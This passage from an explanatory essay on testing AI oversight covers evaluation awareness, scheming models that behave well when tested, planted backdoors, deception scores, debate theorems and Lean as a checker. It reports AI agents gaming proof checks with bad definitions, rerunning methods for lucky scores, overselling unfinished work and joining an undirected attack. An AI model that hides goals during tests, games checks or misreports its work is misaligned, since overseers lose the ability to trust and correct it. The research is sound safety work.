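A laboratory experiment would give 80 for method A and 60 for method B whichever row of the table was true. Repeating it with more subjects or better overseers would make these figures more precise but would not reveal the −200, the −10 or the chance of scheming. If that chance is above about 9.5%, method B is better, even though it scores lower in every experiment.

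Good behaviour in the experiment is not much evidence against scheming. Suppose a model with no hidden goals passes the test 80% of the time, because it sometimes makes honest mistakes, while a capable schemer that recognises the test always passes. A pass then raises the probability of scheming from 10% to about 12%. It would lower the probability only if schemers failed more than 20% of the time, for example by not recognising the test and giving themselves away. The value of the evidence therefore depends on how well models can tell tests from real use.

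Roger recommends estimating the three quantities separately. Experiments that resemble real use give the value without scheming, and tests against a model that is trying to cause harm give the value with scheming. The chance of scheming has to be a rough guess, based on knowledge of how training shapes models and on experiments with models too weak to scheme. He doubts that multiplying everything together is always the best way to choose a course of action, since people may reason better about the quantities one at a time.

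### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, and there is evidence that it can grow during ordinary training. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI studied a training run in 2025 and found that the share of test cases in which the model's written reasoning referred to being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

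This figure covers only what the model wrote down. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention a test only as a guess. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures recognition more directly, by asking models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It reports that frontier models can often recognise tests.

They also found that the measurements depend heavily on the method. The choice of model used to generate the transcripts of real use accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the results, enough to change which models ranked highest. A prompt that drew out one model's ability very well could leave another close to chance. A low score may therefore mean only that the researchers used the wrong prompt, and a single percentage for "how often models recognise tests" has little meaning without details of the method.

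Even a reliable figure for how often a model recognises tests would not settle whether a schemer could exploit an experiment. A model that recognised only one test in five and misbehaved in the other four would soon be caught. A careful schemer would behave well whenever it was in doubt and misbehave only when it was sure the situation was real. Its opportunities would depend on how often real use looks unmistakably real, which the rate of recognising tests does not measure. Doubt would also restrain such a model in real use, so realistic tests are useful even if they never catch any misbehaviour.

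A model's awareness that it is being evaluated makes scheming harder to rule out, but it is not evidence that the model is scheming. A model with no hidden goals might also notice that a question looks like an exam question and answer it in the usual way.

### Building the adversary on purpose

Researchers can make a model that misbehaves and test whether their methods can handle it, rather than wait for a scheming model to reveal itself. They call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism, by analogy with the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people.

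*Protocol evaluations* describes a test in which a red team, a group that plays the attacker, trains a model to get around the safety measures. Other researchers then apply their oversight method to the model and check the outcome against correct answers. Hubinger and others published a similar experiment in 2024. They trained a model to be harmful only when its prompt gave a particular year, then trained it further on harmless examples with a different year. The harmful behaviour survived, so harmless behaviour during training was not a reliable sign of a harmless model.

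A planted adversary could also game the experiment if it was capable enough to detect that the test had begun. Roger therefore prefers not to change the adversary's weights after the red team has built it. Researchers first train the real model with their method and record how well it does on the training data. The red team then supplies a harmful model that does equally well on the same data, and the researchers test whether the remaining safeguards can contain it. This prevents the adversary from detecting when the test has begun, as long as the red team's training covered similar situations. The weakness is that a real schemer might deliberately underperform during training, so that training never finds its best performance.

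Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested weak-to-strong training with conflicting goals in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. A small model first taught a larger one to identify the less harmful of two replies. The researchers then repeated the training with a second goal. In some runs, they directly rewarded the larger model for harmful predictions. In others, they also trained it on examples of helpful replies, since helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes conflict.

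The second goal made the strong model wrong on some questions that it would otherwise have got right. Yang and colleagues asked whether the weak supervisor would notice. They counted a question as known to a model if the model, after training on correct labels, gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%. Their measure is:

deception score = new mistakes on questions the strong model knows and the weak one doesn't ÷ all new mistakes

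If the second goal causes 100 new mistakes, and 40 of them are on questions only the strong model knows how to answer, the score is 0.4. In the first set of experiments, nearly all scores were about 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the weakest supervisor. The scores rose as the gap between the models widened. Bootstrapping through a middle-sized model lowered them somewhat.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the strong model works out what its supervisor doesn't know and gives up accuracy on those questions. But the score measures only where the mistakes fall, and in the runs with a direct reward for harmful predictions, the training objective alone could produce that pattern. Whenever the strong model leans towards the harmful answer, training pulls it towards a blend of the supervisor's label, with a weight of 1, and the harmful answer, with a weight of 0.5. If the supervisor gives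 the harmless answer a probability of 0.9, the blend gives it 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6, and the strong model switches to the harmless answer. If the supervisor gives it 0.6, the blend gives it 0.4, and the strong model keeps the harmful answer. The tipping point is a supervisor probability of 0.75, the same threshold below which the study counts a question as unknown to the supervisor.

So the second goal can win wherever the supervisor is unsure, even if the strong model has worked out nothing about its supervisor. This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers saw the same pattern with other thresholds, with the helpfulness examples, and when the strong model learned only which reply the supervisor preferred and not how sure it was. Even then, the supervisor's labels are probably least reliable on the questions it doesn't know, so another goal can override them most easily there.

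Yang and colleagues also tested for deception when the strong model had no second goal. Stronger models made a larger share of their mistakes on questions they could answer and the supervisor could not. The researchers acknowledge that wrong labels from the supervisor could have caused this, and they could not separate that effect from deception. The study is better evidence about harm than about intent. When a strong model serves two goals, much of the harm can occur where its overseer can't see it, and a wider capability gap between them makes this worse.

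Other researchers have planted a goal in a model and asked people to find it. Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and conceal this, and four teams then investigated it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy that outside researchers can use to test their own auditing techniques. Planting the goal restores a way to check results in the study of deception, because the people who planted it know whether an audit has found it.

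### Whether a planted flaw resembles a natural one

A method that works on planted flaws may fail on flaws that arise naturally. Roger illustrates this with a deliberately silly method. Suppose a developer suspects that its training process produces harmful models. It has a red team plant a flaw in a model, then tries to remove the flaw by erasing the model and retraining it from scratch with the same process. This removes every planted flaw but wouldn't fix a natural one, because the same process would produce it again.

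Limiting the computing power a remedy can use would rule out this method, but less obvious methods have the same problem. Any remedy that slightly disturbs a model's weights and then continues the original training might also remove a planted flaw, because the red team added the flaw late and the original training does not support it. A natural flaw may persist because that training keeps restoring it.

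Wen and colleagues improved a method that reads a model's internal activations to detect deliberately bad work. When earlier researchers used the method on a model that Hubinger and others had trained to misbehave on a signal, it scored 99.3% at distinguishing bad programs from good ones, where 50% is chance. On models that had learned to mislead people through reinforcement learning, it did little better than chance. An auditor who had validated the detector on the planted flaw would have trusted it and missed the learned one.

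Chandna and colleagues' criticism complicates this comparison, because if faults in the experiment caused the models to become misleading, the flaw that Wen and colleagues call natural was partly artificial too. Wen and colleagues reply that whether a flaw is intended is a matter of degree, and they stand by their description. The detector's failure is a problem on either view, because even if Chandna and colleagues are right, success on one artificial flaw did not predict success on another.

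The two flaws also differ in what a detector might find. The first model wrote bad programs in response to a signal, and its activations may have registered whether the signal was present. The second had no such signal, and may have had no internal record that its work was bad. If it simply produced the kind of answer that training had rewarded, there may have been no deception to detect. The result is therefore better evidence about reward hacking than about scheming. A schemer would have to keep track of the difference between what it was doing and what its overseers wanted, and a detector might be able to pick that up.

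Researchers could learn more by planting many kinds of flaw in different ways, developing a detector on some and testing it on the rest. A detector that kept working on kinds of flaw its designers had never seen would deserve more trust than one with a near-perfect score on a single kind. It is harder to test whether natural scheming would be similar enough to any of the planted flaws, since researchers would first need a model that they knew had become a schemer by itself. Hubinger would rather not depend on such a test, because he thinks overseers have already lost if a model is actively trying to trick the tools they use to look inside it. He thinks those tools are more useful for understanding training well enough to avoid producing such a model.

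## Testing a frontier model where the answers can be checked

Most experiments so far weaken the overseers, the model or both, so it is unclear whether their results would hold without that weakening. *Protocol evaluations* proposes a test that keeps the frontier model and the best available overseers and changes only the subject they work on.

### A model that has never read about string theory

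Suppose a developer wants to use a powerful AI for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Nobody can reliably score that work, so the developer first tries the same method on string theory, a branch of physics that describes particles as tiny vibrating strings. The test has three steps:

1. The developer removes string theory from the model's training data.
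2. People who know about as much string theory as the best alignment researchers know about alignment (in the post's words, "not much") train the model to do string theory research, using exactly the method planned for alignment research.
3. The developer uses the withheld knowledge to check whether the model's research was any good.

Roger calls this task sandwiching. In ordinary sandwiching, the overseers are weaker than the people who would do the real job. Here the overseers are just as able, and the checkers know more only because physicists have spent decades on the subject.

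This design supports the gap premise better than any experiment with weakened overseers. It uses the same model and people of the same ability as in real oversight, so nobody has to guess how weak the overseers should be or extrapolate from a trend. The result covers only one model, so the developer would have to repeat the test with each successor. The developer must also choose the subject before pretraining, because a model already trained on the string theory papers can't be used for the test.

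The knowledge premise also holds up well, because removing string theory from the pretraining data removes most of the leakage. Some would remain, since books on geometry and particle physics contain ideas that came out of string theory. The remaining leakage is a fair advantage if a model doing alignment research could draw on neighbouring fields to the same extent.

The errors premise gets partial support. The overseers make the mistakes that capable people make at the limits of their knowledge. But they don't know string theory because they never studied it, whereas alignment researchers lack knowledge that nobody has. A newcomer to string theory can also rely on well-tested physics and mathematics, and a field that has adopted a mistaken framework has nothing comparable.

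The tasks premise remains open. A string theorist can check a calculation, but no experiment has confirmed that the theory describes nature, so developers could not use the withheld knowledge to score the model's judgement on that question. Much of alignment research may consist of similar judgements. Roger proposes testing the method on many subjects. He argues that if it works in all of them, it should work for alignment, unless alignment differs from them in a way that changes how the model and the method interact. He thinks developers can probably remove nearly all such differences, with two exceptions.

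One exception is scheming, which breaks the assumption of cooperation here as elsewhere. The other is that a test is much shorter than real use.

### Failures too rare for a short test

An AI that takes a catastrophic action once in every 10,000 tasks would cause about 100 catastrophes over the million tasks its developer plans to give it. A test of 1,000 tasks would have only about a 10% chance of including even one. A perfect result on that test shows, with 95% confidence, only that the AI fails on fewer than about three tasks in 1,000. To rule out a single catastrophe in real use, the developer would have to test the AI on more tasks than it will be given in real use.

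*Protocol evaluations* proposes filling the test with situations in which a catastrophe is possible. If the AI can do serious damage only in the 1% of tasks that give it control of the company's servers, and it fails on one in 100 of those, a test of 1,000 such tasks would almost certainly catch a failure. But the developer has to know in advance which situations are dangerous, and a model may notice that a test in which every task gives it control of the servers looks less like ordinary work.

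The precautions that make the test safe can also hide the failure. An AI that expects guards to stop it has no reason to try to seize control of its own reward. Roger suggests doing some of the string theory inside a secured virtual machine, an isolated simulated computer that researchers can watch but never interfere with. The AI could get a higher score there by breaking the scoring system, so any tendency to do so could appear. But the AI might still expect punishment and hold back more than it would in real use, so even this version could give overly optimistic results.

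### When experts can't keep up with the model

Task sandwiching needs a subject in which people know more than the model, and there are fewer of these each year. In November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems written by mathematicians. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 98% by September 2026 on a later, revised set of FrontierMath's hardest problems.

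Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran their own experiment. They assigned groups of AI agents a field of research and told them to make correct, useful progress, but gave them no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had written more notes, paper drafts and proofs than the two researchers could review in months. The researchers could follow at least some of the work, and they found no major scientific error in the part they checked.

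Expert review is also less reliable than it appears. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had inserted into a manuscript. Panels of model reviewers help less than their size suggests. On one panel, nine model judges made the same mistakes so often that together they were worth about two independent votes.

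In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that AI could produce more work than humans can oversee long before it produces work that experts can't understand. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If those people can't, development of that work would stop until they can.

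Laboratory tests of oversight leave out the shortage of time that overseers may face in practice. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study spent about 20 minutes on each question, whereas someone responsible for thousands of results may have only seconds for each. An audit would help by limiting the work to what people can absorb, but it would not catch a mistake that the people responsible share, since they could still explain the mistaken argument.

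### Formal proof as the checker

In mathematics, a computer can check work that few people can follow. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which mathematicians write proofs as code. Its small kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, whatever the idea behind the proof. The checker would still work if a model surpassed every mathematician, which makes formal proof the closest available stand-in for the superhuman case.

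AI companies have used Lean in this way to support their own claims. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points of a function all lie on one line. The model raised the share proved to lie there from about 42% to more than 66%. Human mathematicians read and condensed the argument, and a later independent proof reached the same bound. OpenAI announced in September that its agents had proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. This claim has less independent support, as Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote later that month that outside mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report, although the proof had passed Lean's check.

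Reviewers still had to check that the formal statement meant what its author said it meant, because Lean checks only that the statement follows from its assumptions. Suppose a model has to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem. If the model defines a "prime" as any positive whole number, the proof is trivial, because every such even number is 1 plus another positive whole number, and Lean would accept it. Lean can list the unproved assumptions behind a proof, but this list would not reveal the false definition.

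Models do take such shortcuts. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a research swarm in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. In another study, an audit rejected 19 of 44 accepted proofs because they contained a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. The placeholder is easy to detect, but catching a bad definition requires reading it.

Reading the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than reading the proof. But *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) warns that the formal output of recent agent projects is too large for one person to read, understand and check in full.

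Lean's kernel can be wrong too. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on a "summer of Lean soundness bugs", meaning faults that could let Lean accept a false theorem. AI agents helped to expose them. Developers can repair known bugs, so these faults are no reason to abandon Lean as a checker. But training that rewards a model for getting proofs past Lean also rewards it for finding new bugs. Similarly, the AI agents in the weak-to-strong study worked out the correct labels from the scoring server.

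Researchers have begun to use Lean to study oversight. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) introduces LeanCheck, a dataset in which each example contains a theorem, a candidate proof, a short plain-language explanation and a label recording whether Lean accepts the proof. The researchers test whether Lean's verdict can be read from a model's internal activations over the explanation, but the dataset has no overseer who must decide whether to trust the proof.

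A fuller test would hide Lean from the overseers, because if they could use it in training there would be no oversight problem, just as there is none in Go. Researchers could collect statements for which Lean has accepted a proof or a disproof. Two models would debate each statement in ordinary language, and a person who could not settle it alone would choose a side. The researchers would score the judges' choices against Lean's results. They could then move to harder statements to see whether judges stay accurate when the mathematics is beyond any expert, which no human-checked test can show. The results would be weak evidence about oversight in subjects without proofs.

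### AI agents that fix measurable failures

The string theory test was meant to prepare for alignment research, and agents already do some of that research. After its agents had raised PGR in weak-to-strong training, Anthropic published a broader study in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and complying with requests designed to get around safety training.

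Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on the model and received scores on three to five public benchmarks, without seeing the test questions. Like PGR, each score was the share of a gap that a method closed, here the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so a method could not win by excelling on only one.

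The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which is good evidence that a single measure of alignment can mislead.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each devising methods, and contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which favours lucky results. Chen and colleagues therefore take the result as evidence that agents can supply many more promising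 methods than people can, rather than as a direct comparison.

The fixes may also have harmed the models' abilities more than the headline results suggest. The models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's check on general ability could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so these declines passed it.

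A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it might have missed tricks that the agents did not recognize as cheating.

Chen and colleagues then tried having one model align a slightly stronger one, which is closer to the future they have in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, against 72% for the released model. This is encouraging for overseeing models in small steps, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the score may overstate how well its training data worked.

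### The case that errors will go undetected

Bowkis and colleagues argue that handing alignment research to agents could go badly even if none of them is scheming. Their argument has five premises:

1. Before deploying a new model, developers need an accurate estimate of the chance that it is scheming.
2. Making this estimate involves tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
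3. Agents that learn from flawed judgement will make systematic errors on these tasks, and human reviewers will miss them.
4. Reviewers will find these errors harder to spot than errors in human research.
5. Developers can't safely correct the errors by trial and error, because a mistaken estimate could release a dangerous model before anyone notices.

The conclusion is that agents could produce convincing evidence that a dangerous model is safe, with no intention to deceive.

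Two of the tasks in the second premise are deciding how much a result on a substitute measure, such as an honesty test, reveals about behaviour in real use, and combining many results that may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 50% chance of scheming, and ten studies then find no sign of it. Each study had a 90% chance of finding nothing if the model was not scheming and a 30% chance if it was. If the studies are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about one in 59,000.

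Suppose that all ten studies depend on the same assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, each study finds nothing 90% of the time whether or not the model is scheming. If all ten studies find nothing, the probability of scheming is still about one in 11, and more studies with the same assumption would barely change it. The developer can therefore end up far too confident even if no single study contains a mistake.

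Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons for the fourth premise. Training on human approval leaves the errors that people don't catch. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model share blind spots, and they produce so much work that hidden connections between results become harder to trace. Some arguments may be too difficult for human readers to follow.

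Present models provide some evidence for this. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by Ryan Greenblatt, reports that AI agents often oversell unfinished work, mostly on tasks that are hard to check. AI reviewers sometimes believed these accounts, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. This is one researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually hard tasks. He gives about a 70% chance that these problems will shrink greatly within a year, but thinks similar ones will very likely persist where experts often disagree about what counts as good work.

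Chen and colleagues reply to Bowkis and colleagues that their own study used an objective benchmark, not a fallible person's judgment, to test whether a fix works. This is a good answer for failures that have benchmarks. But someone still has to judge whether a benchmark for deception measures the deception that matters, which is the kind of task the second premise describes. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to open-ended research, and that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

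A more general reply is that models trained on checkable tasks already do well on less easily checked ones, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can judge writing reliably, so the models' success there reflects good feedback and is little evidence about tasks where the feedback is wrong.

The fifth premise seems the most open to challenge while models are still limited. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that nobody had directed. Investigators reconstructed what had happened, and developers could learn from it. A developer who releases each model gradually, with restricted access, may get several such warnings. This objection depends on failures staying visible and survivable as models improve, and an agent's safety estimate could be wrong about that.

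Bowkis and colleagues also suggest ways to test their claims. Researchers could give agents problems that people solved only after the model's training data ended, which keeps the answers out of that data without removing a subject from it. They could also have a red team direct an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, then ask other researchers, with AI help, to find them. The share of errors they missed would directly measure how well the reviewers work. The test would include only errors that somebody knew how to plant, so it would not cover mistakes that the whole field shares.

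## Experiments and worst-case arguments as standards of proof

Two researchers could agree on every result of the test with planted errors and still disagree about whether it had shown a method to be safe. Under the standard of empirical adequacy, a method is acceptable if it works on the models that training produces. Under the worst-case standard, it also has to work on every other model that we can't rule out.

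Paul Christiano has analysed a method that shows the difference between the two standards. An AI proposes plans and predicts what a set of cameras would record if people carried out each one. People then choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. Suppose researchers use this method to run a warehouse, inspect the warehouse after each of 500 plans, and find that 490 turned out as the video had shown.

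By the standard of empirical adequacy, this is good evidence that the method works for this AI and probably for similar ones. Someone applying the worst-case standard asks whether a dangerous AI could have produced the same 490 successes. In Christiano's failure story, the AI understands the world better than the people watching the videos, and it finds a plan to control the cameras through a software setting that no viewer would notice. Fake footage can look better than any real outcome, so people choose that plan. An AI that had not yet found such a plan would have passed the warehouse test.

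An experiment rules out only the models that would have failed it. Empiricists then ask which of the remaining models training is likely to produce, while theorists ask which would do the most harm.

### Looking for a story in which the method fails

Christiano turned the worst-case standard into a way of doing research, which goes roughly like this:

1. Propose a training strategy.
2. Look for a plausible story in which it produces an AI that deceives its developers and resists correction, or in which it costs too much to compete with less safe methods.
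3. Add detail to the story until it either contradicts something we know or becomes convincing.
4. If the story is convincing, change the strategy or add an assumption, and start again.

One answer to the camera problem is to give people AI assistants that point out what a plan would do. In Christiano's failure story for this strategy, the AI found its model of the physical world by searching through a huge number of possibilities. No assistant could repeat that search or divide it into pieces small enough to check, so people would have to trust the AI's predictions about events outside the cameras' view.

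The next strategy was to search only for models of the world that people can understand. Christiano imagined an AI that predicted the video by simulating individual atoms and had no separate concept of a camera or a person. People could follow the simulation and still not know whether anyone had tampered with the cameras. This scenario was contradictory, because a computer can't simulate in full detail a scene that contains the computer itself. But a less extreme version, in which the AI's concepts are merely more basic than ours, avoided the contradiction.

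A theorist can take an afternoon, without any data, to think of a way a method could fail on a kind of AI that nobody has built, whereas an experimenter has to wait until the AI exists. An experiment can show that a method fails the worst-case standard, since a failure that has happened is certainly plausible, but it can't show that a method meets the standard, because that would require testing every model consistent with what we know.

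Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He expected the support for such a strategy to be, at best, some convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to find a flaw, which he would not call a proof of safety. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that theory would produce no big insights and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted both to proceed in parallel.

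The weak point of worst-case arguments is their reliance on "plausible" stories of failure. A mathematician who claims that an algorithm is slow on some road network can draw the network. But a story about a future AI always leaves something out, so whether it is plausible is partly a matter of judgement, and researchers may reject a method that would have worked because of a story that could never happen.

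Theorists don't always insist on the worst case. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes some recent work at Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to estimate a neural network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as by running it on many sample inputs. ARC has an algorithm that does this more efficiently than sampling for one simple kind of network. If this worked for large models, it might help with failures too rare to turn up in a short test. But the guarantee holds only on average over networks with random weights, which trained networks don't have.

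### Whether the bar is too high

Several rules can fit the same training data equally well, as with the physicists' labels before anyone had rejected the aether. Cotra describes the worst-case standard as assuming that the model will learn whichever of these rules is worst for people. She doubts that any method can meet this standard because Christiano treats a method as unsafe unless someone has an argument in advance that it is safe.

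Hubinger agreed, and called this one of his biggest disagreements with Christiano. He still thought researchers would learn a lot by finding out how far the project could go. Yudkowsky objected from the other side that assuming the worst aptly described humanity's whole experience with machine learning. Cotra answered that many researchers disagree and point to cases where networks generalise much as people do, though she did not find their arguments especially compelling.

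The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, shows how a worst-case result can mislead. Computer scientists know of no fast method guaranteed to work for every map, but they have fast methods for some restricted kinds of map. An oversight method could similarly fail on some conceivable models but work on all the ones developers train. However, a route planner can see what kind of map they have by looking at it, while overseers would need some way of knowing which kind of model they had.

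In a discussion of Christiano's method, Yudkowsky called an AI that deceives its developers the default result of optimising for almost anything. Someone replied that most possible bridge designs would collapse, but it would be foolish to bet that the next real bridge will collapse on the day it opens. Yudkowsky answered that the comparison depends on somebody knowing how to design a bridge that stands up, and that nobody can yet do the equivalent for AI.

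### Wentworth's doubts about experiments

The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes two arguments against relying on experiments, and neither depends on the worst-case standard. In *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* (2022), he argues that most experiments measure something other than what the experimenter intended. He once worked for a start-up that tested changes to its sign-up pages. Swapping two screens seemed to show which one users cared about more. He later found that slow servers were driving users away, and that some changes had worked only because they hid the delay.

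At least two studies of oversight fit this pattern. In both, the original researchers reported a real effect, and others found a different explanation for part of it. Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that much of the gain in the first sandwiching experiment came from people deferring to the model. Chandna and colleagues found that, in the experiment on misleading answers, the training software had cut most of each story.

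Wentworth's remedy is to measure many things at once. He retells Richard Feynman's story of a researcher who tried to train rats to enter the third door down from wherever they started. The rats kept going back to the door where the food had been. The researcher repainted the doors, disguised the smell of the food and hid the lights, but the rats still found that door. They were recognising the sound of the floor, and could no longer do so once he covered it with sand.

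You can't identify a cause like that from a single PGR. Burns and colleagues also measured other things, including how often the strong model repeated its supervisor's mistakes, and people can argue about copying only because of those results. But measuring more things makes a false positive more likely. Someone who measures 20 unrelated things, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of at least one.

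Wentworth makes a second argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. He thinks humanity will probably survive if this works for AI, so the danger lies mostly in cases where it doesn't, and he wants researchers to concentrate on those.

Trial and error stops working when problems stay out of sight. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They fix some errors but also write programs that fail without reporting it. He thinks RLHF does the same, because it rewards behavior whose problems people fail to notice. This would, in his view, remove the warnings that would have led them to the remaining problems.

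Some problems are hard to see even when nobody is hiding them. In another of his examples, a medieval lord watches an enemy's alchemist mix dung, coal and brimstone. One AI tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another says that the ceremony lets the enemy see distant places. The lord could let them argue, but he knows too little to tell which is right. This is an objection to debate as well as to experiments, since the lord may lack the minimum ability that debate needs in a judge.

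### The record of engineering

Empiricists can accept much of this and still want the experiments, because engineers can learn about a critical system beforehand even when it must work at the first attempt. Before the first Moon landing, which had to succeed, NASA tested the engines, the docking and the lander in flight. Empiricists expect that researchers can similarly test parts of oversight methods on weaker models.

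The lunar lander analogy is limited because a lander doesn't behave differently when it is being tested, as a model might. But researchers can sometimes study a hidden problem by creating a version they can observe. Nobody could observe whether a model would withhold what it knew about a question that people can't answer, so Mallen and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers to questions with known answers. This let them compare methods on a problem that had seemed untestable.

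Problems also vary in how easily people can see them. Wentworth gives leaded petrol as an example of a harm that laboratory tests missed because it took decades to appear. People eventually noticed and removed the lead. Trial and error worked, but very slowly and after great damage, which would not be good enough if the harm were irreversible.

His argument about where to focus is sound only if someone else is doing the ordinary work of finding and fixing visible problems. If nobody does that work well, disaster could also happen in the cases he expects people to survive. A 2025 reply, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, considers whether developers with a fairly powerful AI that mostly accepts correction could improve it step by step until it always does. The reply takes the possibility seriously but argues that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would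 probably fail.

Burns and colleagues write that the trust needed for superhuman models will not come from "strong benchmark performance alone", and they want to understand when and why a method works.

Yudkowsky has suggested that if a method turns poor human answers into good ones, the researchers should list the conditions that held in their experiment and might be necessary for the method's success. For example, the AI may have been too weak to model human psychology, or training may have applied only a little pressure. Experimenters could then test the conditions one at a time. A theorem has an advantage here because its proof supplies the list.

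### What a theorem about debate proves

In the debate experiments, judges read the models' full arguments. A superhuman model's full argument might be too long for anyone to read, so theorists study recursive debate, in which the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small point. In a debate over a change to a large program, a critic might claim that one function returns the wrong value. The debaters then disagree about one step of that function, and finally about which version of a software library the company uses, which is all the judge has to check.

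The weakness of recursive debate is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so that one part must be wrong but neither side can find out which.

Suppose the dishonest debater claims that 10,403 is prime. It divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. The opponent can win by pointing to the range that contains 101, because 101 × 103 = 10,403. If the number is hundreds of digits long, a quick test can show that it isn't prime, but there may be no one who can find a factor. The opponent then knows that one of the ten claims is false but can only guess which.

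*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, answers the question and divides the argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The two repeat this until they reach a question a person can judge. The prover earns a reward for being right about the direction and size of the estimator's errors.

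In the example with the long number, the estimator gives each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. The prover can say that 90% is too low for some range, but it can't tell which range contains a factor. If the debate settled whether the challenged range contains one, the prover would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 one time in ten, so the dishonest argument would no longer gain it anything on average.

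This comes at a price, because the estimator could give the same answers if the number really was prime, and an honest prover would then earn very little. The theorem therefore guarantees an honest prover a reward only if its arguments are stable, in the following sense:

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × the largest chance that any one subclaim is wrong

When ρ is small, modest doubts about the parts can't overturn the whole. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and we conclude that most of the studies support the drug. Ten of the 40 would have to be flawed to remove the majority. In the worst case, a random ten of the 40 are always flawed, so each has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is always wrong, which makes ρ equal to 4. A proof with 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100, and the argument about ten ranges has a ρ of 10.

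The theorem has two parts. If the prover can answer every subclaim it uses and its arguments are stable, it can earn a certain minimum against any estimator, however powerful. And for every prover, honest or not, and whether or not its arguments are stable, there is an estimator that limits what it can earn:

honest prover's average reward ≥ 1 ÷ ρ^(d + 1)

any prover's average reward ≤ (share of correct answers ÷ ρ^(d + 1)) + η

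d is the number of rounds, and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator does more computation. With ρ = 4 and two rounds, the honest prover's reward is at least 1/64, or about 0.016, while a prover that is right 60% of the time gets at most about 0.009 plus η. As long as η is well below the 0.006 difference, training that raises the prover's reward favours correct answers.

The estimator needs only a limited multiple of the prover's computing power, which is how the theorem deals with obfuscation. But in the proof, that multiple grows roughly eightfold for each extra subclaim per round, so the debaters have to divide arguments into very few parts at a time. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so the answer to any particular one may be wrong.

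A worst-case argument can also be wrong. An earlier version of this theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the paper's current authors found and corrected.

### Which assumptions a laboratory can check

With a theorem like this, an experiment no longer has to show that the whole method works on a superhuman model, which no experiment can. It has only to show that the assumptions hold, and some of them concern questions that people can answer. These are four that researchers could test:

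| Assumption | A possible experiment | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
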